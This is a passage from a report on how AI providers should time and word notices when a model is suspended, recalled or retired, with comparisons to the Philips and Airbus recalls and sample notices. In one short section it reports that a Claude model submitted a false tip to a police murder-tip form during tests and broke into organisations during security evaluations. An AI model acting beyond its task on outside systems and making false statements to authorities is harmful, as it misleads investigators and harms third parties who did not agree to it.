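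Someone who can change or stop the operator's AI system should confirm the notice, and each operator needs a named deputy for that person. An automatic reply or a read receipt isn't enough. The confirmation should state which products use the model and what the operator has done about them, and a reseller should add whether it has told its own customers. To keep the notice from looking like phishing, the sender can leave out links and ask people to confirm by signing in to their usual console.

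The deadlines below are invented, to show how a provider could treat a hospital differently from a small web shop.

| Time without confirmation | Critical operator | Other operator |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Phone the named contact | Wait |
| 1 hour | Phone the deputy, then the duty desk | Wait |
| 4 hours | Ask the reseller to make contact; give the regulator the operator's name | Send a message by a second channel |
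| 24 hours | Ask the regulator to step in | Send a message to a different person |
| 3 days | Continue with the regulator | Phone if the operator's software still requests the model |

At the calling rate worked out earlier, 20 callers could phone 80 critical operators that had not confirmed in 40 minutes.

The last row relies on usage data, which makers of cribs and cars usually lack. The provider of a hosted model can see which customers' software is still requesting a suspended model and can start with those customers. But an operator whose requests have stopped may still not have checked the model's past answers, so the provider also needs the confirmation.

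### When a regulator takes over: the Philips order

The recall of Philips breathing machines shows what happens when a company assumes that a notice reached users because it was sent. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of ventilators and sleep apnoea machines because foam inside them could break down into particles that users could inhale or swallow. The US regulator, the FDA, put the recall in its most serious class. Many patients had received their machines through equipment suppliers, so Philips depended on those suppliers much as a model provider depends on resellers.

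The FDA itself contacted 182 of the suppliers and found that 28, or 15%, did not know about the recall. If a supplier was unaware, its patients probably were too. The agency emailed Philips about this in September and October 2021 and says it got no answer to either email.

On a call that November, Philips replied that it had delivery confirmation for 23 of the 28 suppliers. Citeline's *FDA Orders Philips To Bolster Communications Around Recalled Breathing Machines* quotes the FDA's objection that a delivery receipt does not show that the recipient knows what the notice requires. According to MedTech Dive, the agency wanted better evidence, such as a returned response form or a documented phone call. The receipts were also undated, so those 23 suppliers may have overlooked the notice or received it only after the FDA had named them.

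The FDA also estimated that only about half of users had registered for a replacement. It acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether the rest had never heard of the recall or didn't want a new machine.

On 8 March 2022 the FDA warned Philips that it was considering an order under section 518(a) of the US food and drug law. That section lets the agency compel a company to notify people if a device poses an unreasonable risk of substantial harm and notification is necessary to remove that risk. Philips offered to take the same steps voluntarily, but the FDA issued the order on 10 March because so much time had passed without effective notice. Michael Heyl, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told MedTech Dive that such orders are "fairly rare".

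The order gave Philips two ways to reach patients through its suppliers. It could ask each supplier for its customers' contact details and write to those people within 30 days of receiving them, or it could obtain documents showing that the supplier had forwarded the notice within 30 days. Philips also had to keep using its phone app to track use of the recalled machines and to notify the app's users about registering for a replacement. It had two weeks to submit a plan and 45 days to comply. Philips responded that it had already reached the "vast majority" of US users and expected to comply fully.

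An AI regulator could likewise require a cloud company that resells a model either to hand over its customer list or to prove that the notice went out. A reseller that doesn't want its supplier to know its customers would find the second option easier to accept. In the EU, the market surveillance law that lets authorities order a company to alert end users at risk might support such a demand.

The order's timing is a poor model for AI, because it came almost nine months after the recall began and six months after the FDA first emailed Philips about its test. A regulator could act sooner if it set triggers in advance, such as a certain share of critical operators remaining unconfirmed after a day, or a provider failing to answer the regulator's questions.

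Notifying people again did not solve the whole problem. In May 2022 the FDA (2022) proposed a second order, for repair, replacement or refund, because it judged that patients and their doctors could not readily reduce the risk themselves. FDA's *Federal court enters consent decree against Philips Respironics* describes a later settlement that requires several attempts to contact patients or suppliers about the steps they must take. A repeated notice should do more for an AI system that the operator can switch off or replace without the provider's help, but much less for a hospital whose only scan-reading tool has been recalled.

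## When to send a notice

Philips' patients learned of the recall late partly because the company took delivery receipts as proof that suppliers knew about it. A provider can also lose time before it sends a notice, because it finds the problem late or waits until it is certain.

### Six moments to record

Discovery is when someone at the provider learns of a problem, and the decision is when a person with authority chooses what to do about it. The switch-off is when the system stops answering. The first notice goes to the people affected, updates follow while anything is still changing, and the all-clear is the notice that the system is safe to use again or will not return. The order can vary. In June, Anthropic sent its first notice 69 minutes before the switch-off.

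A provider that records only the total delay can't tell which step was slow. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

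The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model made it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. A faster notice procedure could have shortened the delay by at most nine days. To shorten it further, Anthropic would have needed to check more closely what its model was doing during tests.

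The nine-day delay is still hard to justify, because a first phone call doesn't require a finished investigation. Anthropic was reviewing several incidents at the time, some involving government agencies, and may have wanted to brief everyone together.

The police could not have shortened the delay. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that they learned of the tip from Anthropic and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and unseen by any investigator. The harm was therefore small, but Anthropic could not have known that on 28 September, since only the police could check whether a detective had followed it up. When a system harms an outsider, the provider may have to contact them to find out how serious the harm is.

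Outsiders often can't detect such an incident. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during security tests and that two of the organisations hadn't noticed. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (Ghaffary), the Trump administration announced in October that it now requires AI companies to notify affected parties.

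### Before, at or after the switch-off

How much warning to give operators depends mainly on whether the system does more harm running or switched off. Notice before the switch-off gives them time to prepare, but the system keeps running in the meantime. If they are told only afterwards, they cannot prepare and may spend hours looking for a fault in their own software.

| Situation | Best time for the first notice | Reason |
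|---|---|---|
| Planned retirement | Weeks or months before | The model is still safe to use, and operators need time to test a replacement |
| Legal order | As soon as the provider decides to comply, with a cut-off time | Operators can finish running jobs if the order leaves any time |
| Dangerous behaviour | At the switch-off | Any warning period prolongs the danger |
| Staff must take over by hand | Before, by as long as the handover takes | A sudden gap may do more harm than the faulty system |
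| Downloaded weights | Immediately | The provider has no switch, so harm continues until recipients act |

A notice sent after the switch-off makes sense mainly when advance warning would help an attacker, and then the gap should be minutes.

Timing a notice is difficult when a system is dangerous but people can't do without it. Suppose an emergency call centre uses a hosted model to rank calls by urgency, and the provider finds that it ranks some urgent calls too low. With invented figures, the faulty model does 100 units of harm an hour, while having no ranking and too few staff does 400. The centre needs 40 minutes to call in more people. Switching the model off at once causes about 267 units of harm (400 × 40/60), and giving 40 minutes' warning causes about 67, so the provider should warn first. If the faulty model did more than 400 units of harm an hour, switching it off at once would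 be better.

The provider can't work this out during an emergency unless it already knows how long each critical operator needs to take over. It could get that information from each operator when they sign the contract.

### Notice periods for planned retirements

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations* list notice periods for model retirements, as do similar pages from OpenAI and DigitalOcean, a cloud company that offers access to models.

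| Company | Minimum notice | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Amazon Bedrock and the version that Google manages have their own dates |
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 months for specialised versions | As little as 2 weeks for previews; shorter for safety or legal reasons |
| Google | No fixed minimum | Promises "advance notice" of the exact date |
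| DigitalOcean | 14 days | Second email 7 days before |

Anthropic's retirement notices have become shorter. In 2025 it gave users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months' notice, and users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet 114 days. For every retirement it announced in 2026, it gave 60 to 62 days. For example, it announced on 23 November that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January. Much earlier, Anthropic also publishes a date before which it won't retire a model, usually a year after release. Operators can plan around that date, but they have to look it up.

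On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on 14 January. These appear to be general models, for which it promises six months' notice, but it gave three and did not state a reason. OpenAI's API provides each model's shutdown date, so an operator's program can check it daily instead of relying on the email.

Dates can also differ between a provider's own services. In a forum post titled *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer pointed out that one Google page listed no shutdown date for the model while another gave 20 October 2026. Companies also use the word "deprecated" differently. A deprecated model still works at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at DigitalOcean.

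People who use a chatbot directly may get much less warning than developers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "ample notice" after an earlier removal provoked a backlash, according to Nairametrics (2026). OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) said could mean about 100,000 people. Some of them said they felt emotionally attached to it.

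OpenAI said organisations could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Two weeks' notice may be enough for someone who only has to pick another model from a menu, but it is short for someone who relies on the model for company. OpenAI knew from the first removal that some users had needed more time.

### Waiting for certainty or sending now

In an emergency, the provider often has to decide when to send a notice before it knows what went wrong. There are good reasons to wait. Early information may be wrong, and operators may stop useful work because of a fault that doesn't exist. A notice can lead an attacker to erase evidence or use stolen passwords before anyone changes them. Describing a flaw that has no fix yet can show others how to exploit it.

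Some of these problems can be handled by leaving out details instead of delaying the notice. A provider can tell operators to stop using a feature without explaining how to attack it. In October, Anthropic notified each government agency that its models had affected but kept most names out of its public report at the organisations' request. A provider can also publish before its investigation ends. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic described its account as its current understanding and promised to update it if any details changed.

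Delay can also do harm, because operators go on relying on bad answers and rumours spread in the absence of official information. *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake* traces a false claim, spread on Twitter in 2011 after gas tanks exploded near Tokyo, that chemically contaminated rain would fall. Someone posted a correction within 90 minutes, but the rumour kept growing much faster than the corrections. It faded only after the local city hall denied it, about 21 hours after it began. The rumour might have been slowing by then anyway, but the denial coincided with a sharp rise in corrections.

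A provider should probably answer a rumour publicly only once it has reached many customers, because a denial can spread the claim to people who had never heard it. Official corrections also don't always work. *COVID-19–Related Rumor Content, Transmission, and Clarification Strategies in China* covers four rumours that health authorities denied. The share of media reports that repeated the rumour fell in three cases, in one of them from 80.2% to 12.5%, but rose from 10.8% to 60.5% in the fourth. Even where the share fell to 12.5%, the number of reports repeating the rumour grew from 534 to 5,685, because total coverage grew far more.

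#### A simple rule

Four quantities are enough for a rough decision:

- *q* is the chance that the alarm is false.
- *h* is the harm per hour that a notice would prevent if the alarm is real.
- *T* is the number of hours the provider needs to confirm the problem.
- *C* is the cost of a false alarm.

If the provider waits and the problem is real, the harm is *hT*. If it sends the notice at once and the alarm is false, the cost is *C*. Weighting each by its probability, the provider should send now when:

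(1 − *q*)*hT* > *qC*

Suppose *q* = 0.3, *h* = 100, *T* = 6 and *C* = 500. The expected loss is 0.7 × 100 × 6 = 420 from waiting and 0.3 × 500 = 150 from sending now, so the provider should send now. Waiting would be better only if the provider could confirm the problem within a little over two hours, or if the chance of a false alarm were above about 55%.

The rule assumes that harm accumulates at a steady rate, that a notice stops it at once and that the investigation gives a definite answer after *T* hours. It also requires measuring harm and cost in the same unit, which is hard when the harm is a missed tumour and the cost is a lost day's work.

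The least realistic assumption is that a notice stops all harm. If only 23% of recipients act, as in the invented example at the start of this report, sending now prevents 23% of the 420, or about 97. That is less than 150, which favours waiting if the cost of a false alarm stays the same. But that cost also falls if it comes from operators stopping work needlessly, because fewer of them stop. If the harm prevented and the cost of a false alarm shrink by the same proportion, the original answer stands. Lost trust may not fall in proportion, since people can lose trust in a provider without having acted on its notice.

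For a hosted model, switching it off and sending a notice are separate decisions with different values of *h*. Once the model is off, it can't give new harmful answers, so *h* covers only disrupted work and past answers that nobody has checked.

The provider can also reduce the loss from a false alarm by asking operators to do less. With *q* = 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better, because its expected loss is 120, compared with 400 for sending now. If the provider instead asks operators only to have a person check the riskiest answers, and this reduces the loss from a false alarm to 100, the expected loss from sending now drops to 80. Sending now is then better, provided that the checks prevent most of the harm.

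### The Airbus recall of November 2025

Airbus had to make such a decision about software in A320 aircraft after one of the planes briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* links the incident to a JetBlue flight on 30 October. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could disrupt a flight-control computer running one version of its software.

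Airbus signed its bulletin to airlines, *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), at 5:11pm Paris time on 28 November, 29 days after that flight. The company told airlines to return to the previous version before the next flight, which it estimated would take three hours of labour. It also asked them to acknowledge the bulletin and report within a week of finishing the work. The same day, Airbus (2025) told the public about the cause and warned of disruption to passengers.

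The European aviation regulator, EASA, ordered the change the same day. Its order took effect on 29 November and allowed an aircraft up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the US regulator sent an emergency order directly to all known US owners and operators, and it bound each of them from the day they received it. For everyone else, the order was officially published and took effect on 6 January. Because a direct notice starts the recipient's legal duty in this system, a regulator has a strong reason to establish when it arrived.

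Airbus (2025) reports that by 1 December, fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change. That is a completion rate of over 98% in three days, far above the rates for household products.

Airbus sent the notice before it had settled every detail. It revised the bulletin later the same day and again the next day, partly to clarify which aircraft it covered. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026) clarified the definition of the affected part and still described the computer's malfunction as a "possible contributing factor". Waiting would have been a mistake because a false alarm would have meant a few hours of work per aircraft and some cancelled flights, whereas EASA's worst case was a movement that could exceed what the aircraft's structure could bear.

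The Airbus recall was probably about as fast as a recall by notice can be. Airbus knew its customers, the law kept unmodified aircraft from carrying passengers, and a trusted older version of the software already existed. ch-aviation reports that the software fix mostly reversed a recent update and could be done between flights, though some older aircraft needed new hardware. AI operators usually have no regulator ordering them to stop, and many have no tested older version to return to. But unlike Airbus, the provider of a hosted model can restore an earlier version itself, without waiting for thousands of customers.

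### False alarms and retractions

At 8:07am on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a real alert during a drill. People received warnings of an incoming ballistic missile on their phones, televisions and radios, with instructions to seek shelter. According to the US Federal Communications Commission's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the agency posted its first authoritative denial on social media 13 minutes later. It sent a correction through the alert system 38 minutes after the original alert.

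Staff realised the mistake very quickly, so the agency wasn't waiting for facts. According to FCC testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the checklist for the drill had no step for correcting a false alert. The FCC also concluded that a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, and that a prompt correction over the same systems would have reduced the panic.

*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) compared tweets from the 38 minutes before the retraction with tweets from the 38 minutes after it. Mistrust of the authorities emerged as a theme in the later tweets. Tweets can't show whether the same people would ignore the next alert.

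Research on weather warnings is mixed on that question. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents after hurricane evacuations in 1996 and found little sign that earlier false alarms had made people less willing to leave. Operators of AI systems may react more like the people in tornado areas, because they are likely to receive notices often. A provider should therefore count some loss of attention to future notices as part of *C*, even though nobody has measured it for AI.

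Hawaii's mistake suggests that an AI provider can prepare for a mistaken notice by writing the retraction alongside the notice and naming someone who may send it without a meeting. The retraction should go through every channel that carried the notice, including resellers. Anthropic did not do this on 17 July, when its product falsely demanded credits and it posted the correction on its status page but not in the product.

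A retraction should also stay attached to the mistaken notice, because people will keep finding the original. *Deprecation notice*, a copy of an OpenAI retirement email on the company's developer forum, was corrected near the top to show that one of the listed models will not be shut down after all, so a developer who finds the list months later will see the correction first.

Operators may need instructions for undoing what they did on the provider's advice. They can switch back from another model, but they can't recover records they deleted. A provider that is still unsure should therefore first ask for steps operators can reverse, such as pausing a tool or setting its outputs aside.

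### A schedule

The times below are suggestions for an emergency. No study has tested them on AI notices.

| Step | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First notice to critical operators | Within minutes of the decision, and before the switch-off if losing the system would do more harm than leaving it on | Staff need time to take over |
| First notice to everyone else | At the switch-off | Their software is about to fail, and rumours can spread within hours |
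| Notice to affected outsiders | The day the provider identifies them | They may have no other way to find out, and only they can check some of the damage |
| Updates | Hourly on the first day, then daily, and at once if the instructions change | Operators have to decide whether to wait or find a replacement |
| Retraction, if the notice was wrong | Within minutes, through every channel the notice used | People keep acting on the mistaken notice |
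| Closing notice | When the system returns, or when the provider decides that it won't | Operators need to know whether to test it again or make their fallback permanent |

Each update should include the time of the next one, even if the provider expects to have nothing new by then. Anthropic promised an update in its June statement and still had not provided it in September. An operator can plan around a message that reports no change, but if no message comes, the operator can't tell whether there is no news or the provider has forgotten to send the update.

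For a planned retirement, the first notice should come months ahead, with reminders 30 and 7 days before the end for operators who have put off preparing. Whether or not the shutdown was planned, the closing notice should go to everyone who received the first one. If the system was only suspended, an operator that misses the closing notice might keep staff on manual work for weeks after the system is safe to use again.

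## What a notice should say

Anthropic's June status entry gave operators no cut-off time, and the company's statement gave them no instructions. Emergency warnings often have the same gaps, and researchers have studied for decades what a warning must contain for people to act on it.

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a review of more than 200 studies for FEMA, the US emergency management agency, concluded that a warning needs five kinds of information: who is sending it, what the hazard is, which places are at risk, how much time people have, and what to do. Each has to be specific. Telling people to "get to high ground" isn't enough, because people may disagree about what counts as high ground, so officials should define it, for example as ground higher than the top of City Hall. A notice that asks an operator to "review affected workflows" is also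 too vague if the operator can't tell which workflows are affected.

Mileti and Sorensen also reject the common advice to keep warnings short. People in serious danger want information, and if the message is brief they turn to neighbours and rumours for the rest. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes this search for information, which researchers call milling, as basic human behaviour that delays protective action after any kind of alert.

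That advice probably applies only partly to AI. People in the path of a flood will read a long warning, but an engineer with forty unread alerts may not. BEIS's *Insights into product recall effectiveness* (2020), from what was then the UK's business ministry, cites research showing that people tend to read only the first sentence of a warning label. A notice can serve both kinds of reader if it puts the danger and the main instruction first and the details after them.

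Experiments partly support sending complete messages. *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) describes a test in which 973 New Yorkers each read one of three alerts about one of five hazards, such as a blackout or a chemical release. Two of the alerts followed common practice, and one of those was incomplete. Sutton's team built the third from a library of prepared phrases. The alerts built from prepared phrases improved understanding, belief and people's confidence that they could protect themselves. The team found no differences in whether people decided to act or went looking for more information. A repeat with 1,676 people in five other cities also favoured the prepared phrases.

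*Content Mapping* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about a wildfire and a chemical release with one element removed at a time. The effects differed by element and by hazard, so nobody can yet rank the elements for AI notices or tell a provider with little space which one to leave out. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found all five elements in only 8.5% of 6,080 phone alerts sent by US officials, with the source and the time missing most often. An AI provider that writes its first notice during an emergency is unlikely to do better.

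### The parts of a notice

An AI notice needs the same five elements, plus a few that floods don't require.

| Part | What to include | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The organisation's full name | To judge whether to believe the notice |
| System and version | The product name the reader sees, the model behind it, and the dates affected | To work out whether the notice concerns them |
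| What happened | Suspension, recall, retirement or compromise; the cause, if known; whether the system will return | To decide whether to wait or find a replacement |
| Danger | What can go wrong, for whom, and how badly | To see why the effort is worthwhile |
| What to do now | Steps in order, with a deadline | To act without having to work out a plan |
| What still works | Features and models that the problem does not affect | To avoid switching off too much |
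| Past outputs | Which answers to keep, recheck or discard | To find harm that has already happened |
| Next update | A time, with its time zone | To plan staff and fallbacks |
| Where to check and ask | A page the reader can find without a link, and a phone number | To rule out a forgery and get help |

FEMA's *Writing an Effective Alert, Continued!* (2019) recommends opening short messages with the source, because research shows that it works best there. In longer messages the source can come at the end.

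A notice should say whether people can still rely on the system's past outputs, which a provider can easily forget to mention. If the provider suspended the model because of an export order, the notice can simply say, "You can keep using the answers you already have." If the model made errors, the notice needs the date when they began and a way to find the affected answers. A provider that doesn't know the start date should give the earliest plausible one, since an operator can narrow a search later but won't look at records outside the dates in the notice.

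The list of what still works should include the reason it still works. Mileti and Sorensen advise telling people outside the danger area why they are safe, because a warning reaches many more people than it concerns. An operator that reads only "text requests still work" may wonder whether the provider has checked. Adding "the fault is in the part that reads images, and text requests don't use it" gives the operator a reason it can evaluate.

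As the facts change, updates can contradict each other and confuse readers. Mileti and Sorensen recommend repeating the last message, then explaining what has changed and why. If the affected period grows from two days to six, the update should give both figures, or operators that have already checked two days may think they have finished.

The notice that closes an incident should also include instructions. Sutton contrasts two messages about a bomb threat in Portland. One announced that officials had cancelled the threat message and lifted orders to stay indoors. The other added that the area was safe and people could return. In experiments, complete messages like the second made it easier for people to decide what to do and reduced their search for information. "Incident resolved" on a status page resembles the first message. Operators also need to know whether to switch back and whether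 the model now behaves differently.

### The EU's recall template

EU law already prescribes much of this for consumer products. The European Union (2026) lists the contents of a recall notice in Article 36 of its General Product Safety Regulation, and the European Commission's *Product Safety Recall* template arranges them under fixed headings:

1. **Product Safety Recall**, with the date.
2. **[Company name] recalls [product]**, with a picture, the brand, batch or serial numbers, and where, when and by whom the product was sold.
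3. **Why is this product dangerous?** The company must state the hazard and its cause.
4. **What to do.** The company must tell consumers to stop using the product immediately and explain the next step, such as returning it or installing a software update.
5. **Remedies for consumers**, normally a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund.
6. **Contact**, through a free phone number or an interactive online service.

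A banner also asks readers to tell others, especially if they have lent, given or sold the product to someone else. An apology is optional.

Under the third heading, the company may not use any expression that could make the risk seem smaller. The template lists "voluntary", "precautionary", "discretionary", "in rare situations" and "in specific situations". The company also may not say that it has had no reports of accidents, even if that is true, because this encourages readers to wait for an accident before acting.

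Unlike Article 36, the template lets a company leave out the instruction to stop using a product immediately if people can use it safely for a time under conditions that the notice specifies. This exception would suit some AI systems. For example, a hospital might safely keep using a scan-reading tool for a week if a radiologist also reads every scan, whereas stopping immediately could delay diagnoses. But a company that relied on the exception for a consumer product would depart from the wording of the regulation.

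*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1435* (European Commission, 2024) sets a single template for recall notices so that consumers can recognise and understand them more easily. AI notices would gain from the same consistency, but the template would need changes. A model has no physical serial number, and the template has no heading for past outputs, for what still works or for the next update. The template's request that readers tell others about the recall suits AI unusually well, because the provider often depends on an operator to tell users.

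### The UK test of recall messages

BEIS ran one of the few experiments on the wording of recall notices in 2017 and published it three years later. The 3,024 participants came from an online panel that was meant to represent the UK population. They imagined that they owned a washer dryer with a fault that could start a fire, and each saw one of four notices:

- a plain version for comparison
- the same text with a picture of the danger
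- the same text with the steps in bullet points under "What you should do"
- a version that began by telling readers they were probably affected

People who saw the bulleted steps predicted that they would respond sooner than those who saw the plain version. The picture made people feel more distressed but no more likely to respond. The researchers also offered everyone more information about product recalls, and between 39% and 44% of each group asked for it. The four groups did not differ clearly in how many asked, how many then clicked the link or how long they read. Seeking information is a weak stand-in for returning a washer dryer, but it was the only action the test measured.

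A second part tested the word "voluntary". Participants read two sentences about an electric heater that could give small shocks, with or without the word. Those who saw it rated continuing to use the heater as less dangerous, by between 0.04 and 0.18 points on a five-point scale, but were just as likely to understand that they had to act. In earlier Australian focus groups, by contrast, consumers took a voluntary recall to mean that returning the product was up to them.

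The test's main limitation is that it measured intentions. Most participants said they were very likely to respond, which left little room for a better notice to score higher. Among those who remembered a past recall of a large appliance, 95% said they had complied, while estimates of real response rates range from 10% to 20%. Every participant was also shown the notice, whereas many people never see a real one. Bulleted steps are easy to add and probably help a little, so providers should use them, but the experiment can't show that more people would act on a real notice.

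### Why companies hedge

Companies have a reason to use the words the EU bans. *Consumers' views on text characteristics of product recall notices* (Gerritsen, van Meurs and Diepstraten, 2001) tested versions of a recall notice on 128 female shoppers. Playing down the danger protected the company's image. Praising the company made the notice less clear, while pictures and a visible structure made it clearer. A company that tests drafts only for their effect on its reputation will therefore tend to choose a worse warning.

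Lawyers worry that a frank notice will be treated as an admission in court. Under Article 43 of the EU regulation, an authority's decision to order a recall does not affect how courts assess liability, but this doesn't cover what a company writes on its own initiative. A provider can still describe a fault without judging who is to blame. For example, "The model misread 12 of 400 labels in our tests" is a factual statement that leaves open whether the provider was careless. A vague notice also carries a legal risk if a customer is later hurt by a danger the provider knew about and did not mention.

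Uncertainty is a better reason to hedge, but official advice differs on whether to do so. The EU bans the word "precautionary" from recall notices, while FEMA tells officials who write chemical hazard warnings to state clearly when an instruction is precautionary and to give the likelihood in simple terms. The two rules serve different situations, since a company recalling a heater knows that it is dangerous, whereas officials may have to move people before they know whether a gas cloud will reach them.

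Mileti and Sorensen suggest being open about the facts and definite about the action. In their example, officials warning of a bomb threat admit that they can't know whether there is a bomb and announce that they will act as if there is. AI providers will often be in the same position. A provider could write, "We don't yet know whether this fault affected your account. Stop using the tool until we confirm." This tells the reader as much as the word "precautionary" would, without suggesting that the instruction is optional.

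Security can justify leaving out how an attack works, but rarely which product to stop using.

### One fault, three notices

Larkwell, an invented company, sells a chatbot app to the public, model access to software developers, and a record-keeping tool called WardNote to hospitals. After an update on 3 March, the model sometimes misses the decimal point when reading photos of medicine labels. Larkwell finds the fault on 9 March and switches off photo reading at 2pm UK time.

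#### A member of the public

The bad version:

> **Larkwell is pausing some image features**
>
> As a precaution, we are voluntarily pausing some image features while we investigate a possible problem with dosage extraction in rare situations. We have no reports of harm.

The better version:

> **Larkwell: check any medicine dose the app read from a photo since 3 March.** The Larkwell app has misread some medicine labels. It can miss a decimal point and turn 2.5 mg into 25 mg. Taking ten times the right dose can be dangerous. Do not use a dose that the app read from a photo. Follow the printed label or ask a pharmacist. If you have already taken a dose from the app, compare it with the label now. If you took too much, get medical advice at once, even if you feel well. We switched off photo reading at 2pm today, 9 March. You can still type questions, because the fault affects only photos.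 We will post an update at 6pm UK time, even if we have no news. To check this message, open the Larkwell app and choose Notices. To speak to someone, call the free number listed there.

The first heading could belong to an advertisement. The new one gives the sender, the danger period and the main instruction, so it is useful even to someone who reads nothing else. The new notice replaces "dosage extraction" with a numerical example that anyone can compare with a bottle. It leaves out the softening words and the sentence about having no reports of harm, since a lack of reports proves little six days after the fault began. People who have already taken a wrong dose need help most urgently, so they get their own instruction. The notice contains no link, so a cautious reader doesn't have to trust one.

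#### An operator's engineer

The bad version:

> **Service notice: reduced image quality**
>
> Quality has dropped for some image workloads, and we are deploying mitigations. You may see more errors than usual. Please take appropriate action and monitor our status page.

The better version:

A notice should say what is affected, what went wrong and what operators need to do, as in this example: "Larkwell has turned off image input to `larkwell-vision-4.2`. Please recheck medicine doses read since 3 March. This affects image requests to `larkwell-vision-4.2` and the alias `larkwell-vision-latest` from 3 March 09:00 UTC to 9 March 14:00 UTC, in all regions and through all resellers. The model can miss decimal points in medicine doses, so 2.5 mg may come back as 25 mg. It missed one on 12 of 400 test labels (3%). We don't know the cause yet, or whether other numbers are affected. Image requests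 now return error 503 with the reason `unsafe_output`, and text requests work as before. Today, please stop automatic retries and any automatic switch to a model you haven't tested on labels. Then search your logs for the model names and times above, put stored doses on hold, and tell the people who used those doses. You can copy the wording from our public notice. Version 4.1 read all 400 labels correctly, but test it on your own images before you switch to it. We will post the next update at 18:00 UTC. Please confirm in your console which of your products use this model."

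An engineer reading the first version would probably treat it as an ordinary outage and wait for the errors to pass. The second identifies the fault as unsafe answers and gives the exact model names and times needed to search the logs. It includes the alias because an operator's code may never mention version 4.2. The error rate helps the engineer decide how urgently to check, though a rate from 400 test labels may not hold for blurred photographs taken on a ward. The third step is included because engineers can restore a service without telling anyone who relied on it.

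#### A hospital manager

The bad version:

> **WardNote: technical bulletin**
>
> Please find attached a bulletin on `larkwell-vision-4.2`. Your teams may wish to review relevant processes. WardNote remains available.

The better version:

> **WardNote misread medicine doses from 3 to 9 March. Check patients' records today.** WardNote, supplied by Larkwell, can miss a decimal point when it reads a photo of a medicine label, so 2.5 mg may appear as 25 mg. We don't know how many of your patients this affects. Today, tell every ward to enter doses by hand and have a second person check them. Also ask your chief pharmacist today to check every dose that WardNote read from a photo between 9am on 3 March and 2pm on 9 March, starting with patients who are still taking the medicine. WardNote lists these doses under Reports. Choose one person to lead the check, and give us their name by 4pm. Typed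 notes still work, but photo reading will stay off until at least 12 March, so plan extra staff until then. We will phone your named contact at 6pm with an update. Our duty doctor is available all night on the number in your contract.

The new version uses the name on the ward's screens because the manager may never have heard of the model. It replaces "may wish to review" with three tasks the manager can delegate, ordered to put patients at current risk first. It omits "WardNote remains available", which was true but would have reassured a reader who had most reason to worry. It gives 12 March as the earliest return date, which is enough for a staff rota. Larkwell should also phone, because the danger is serious and the manager may be in meetings all afternoon.

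All three notices give the same dates and the same example of 2.5 mg and 25 mg. Someone at the hospital will probably also see the public notice, and any difference between the notices would take time to clear up.

### Reading level, translation and accessibility

The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

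The sentence in the bad public notice that begins "Out of an abundance of caution" has 28 words and 51 syllables. It scores about grade 17 (10.9 + 21.5 − 15.6), the level of a university graduate. "The Larkwell app has misread some medicine labels" has 8 words and 13 syllables and scores about grade 7, the level of a twelve-year-old.

The formula measures only length, so "Your app is not quite right today" scores below grade 1 even though it gives no instructions. A writer should use the score to find overlong sentences, then check separately for jargon. Sutton advises using familiar words, avoiding abbreviations, and putting only the few words that need attention in capitals.

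The EU requires a consumer recall notice in the language or languages of each member state where the product was on the market. A chatbot available across the whole EU could need all 24 official languages within hours. Translating standard sentences in advance makes that possible, because only the names, dates and specific fault are left to add on the day. The provider should not use the faulty model to translate the notice. Numbers need a separate check, because German and Spanish readers expect 2,5 mg where English uses 2.5 mg, and a mistake there would repeat the fault that the notice describes. Writing out the month avoids confusion, since 3/9 means 3 September to a British reader and 9 March to an American.

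EU recall notices must also be accessible to people with disabilities. If a picture contains essential information, such as where to find a product number, the company has to repeat that information as text that software can read aloud. The same applies to a screenshot showing which menu to open. A notice shouldn't depend on a red label, because some readers can't distinguish the colour, and a phone line needs a written alternative for deaf users. Users should be able to reply as easily by keyboard or voice as by touch.

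### Notices to people attached to a chatbot

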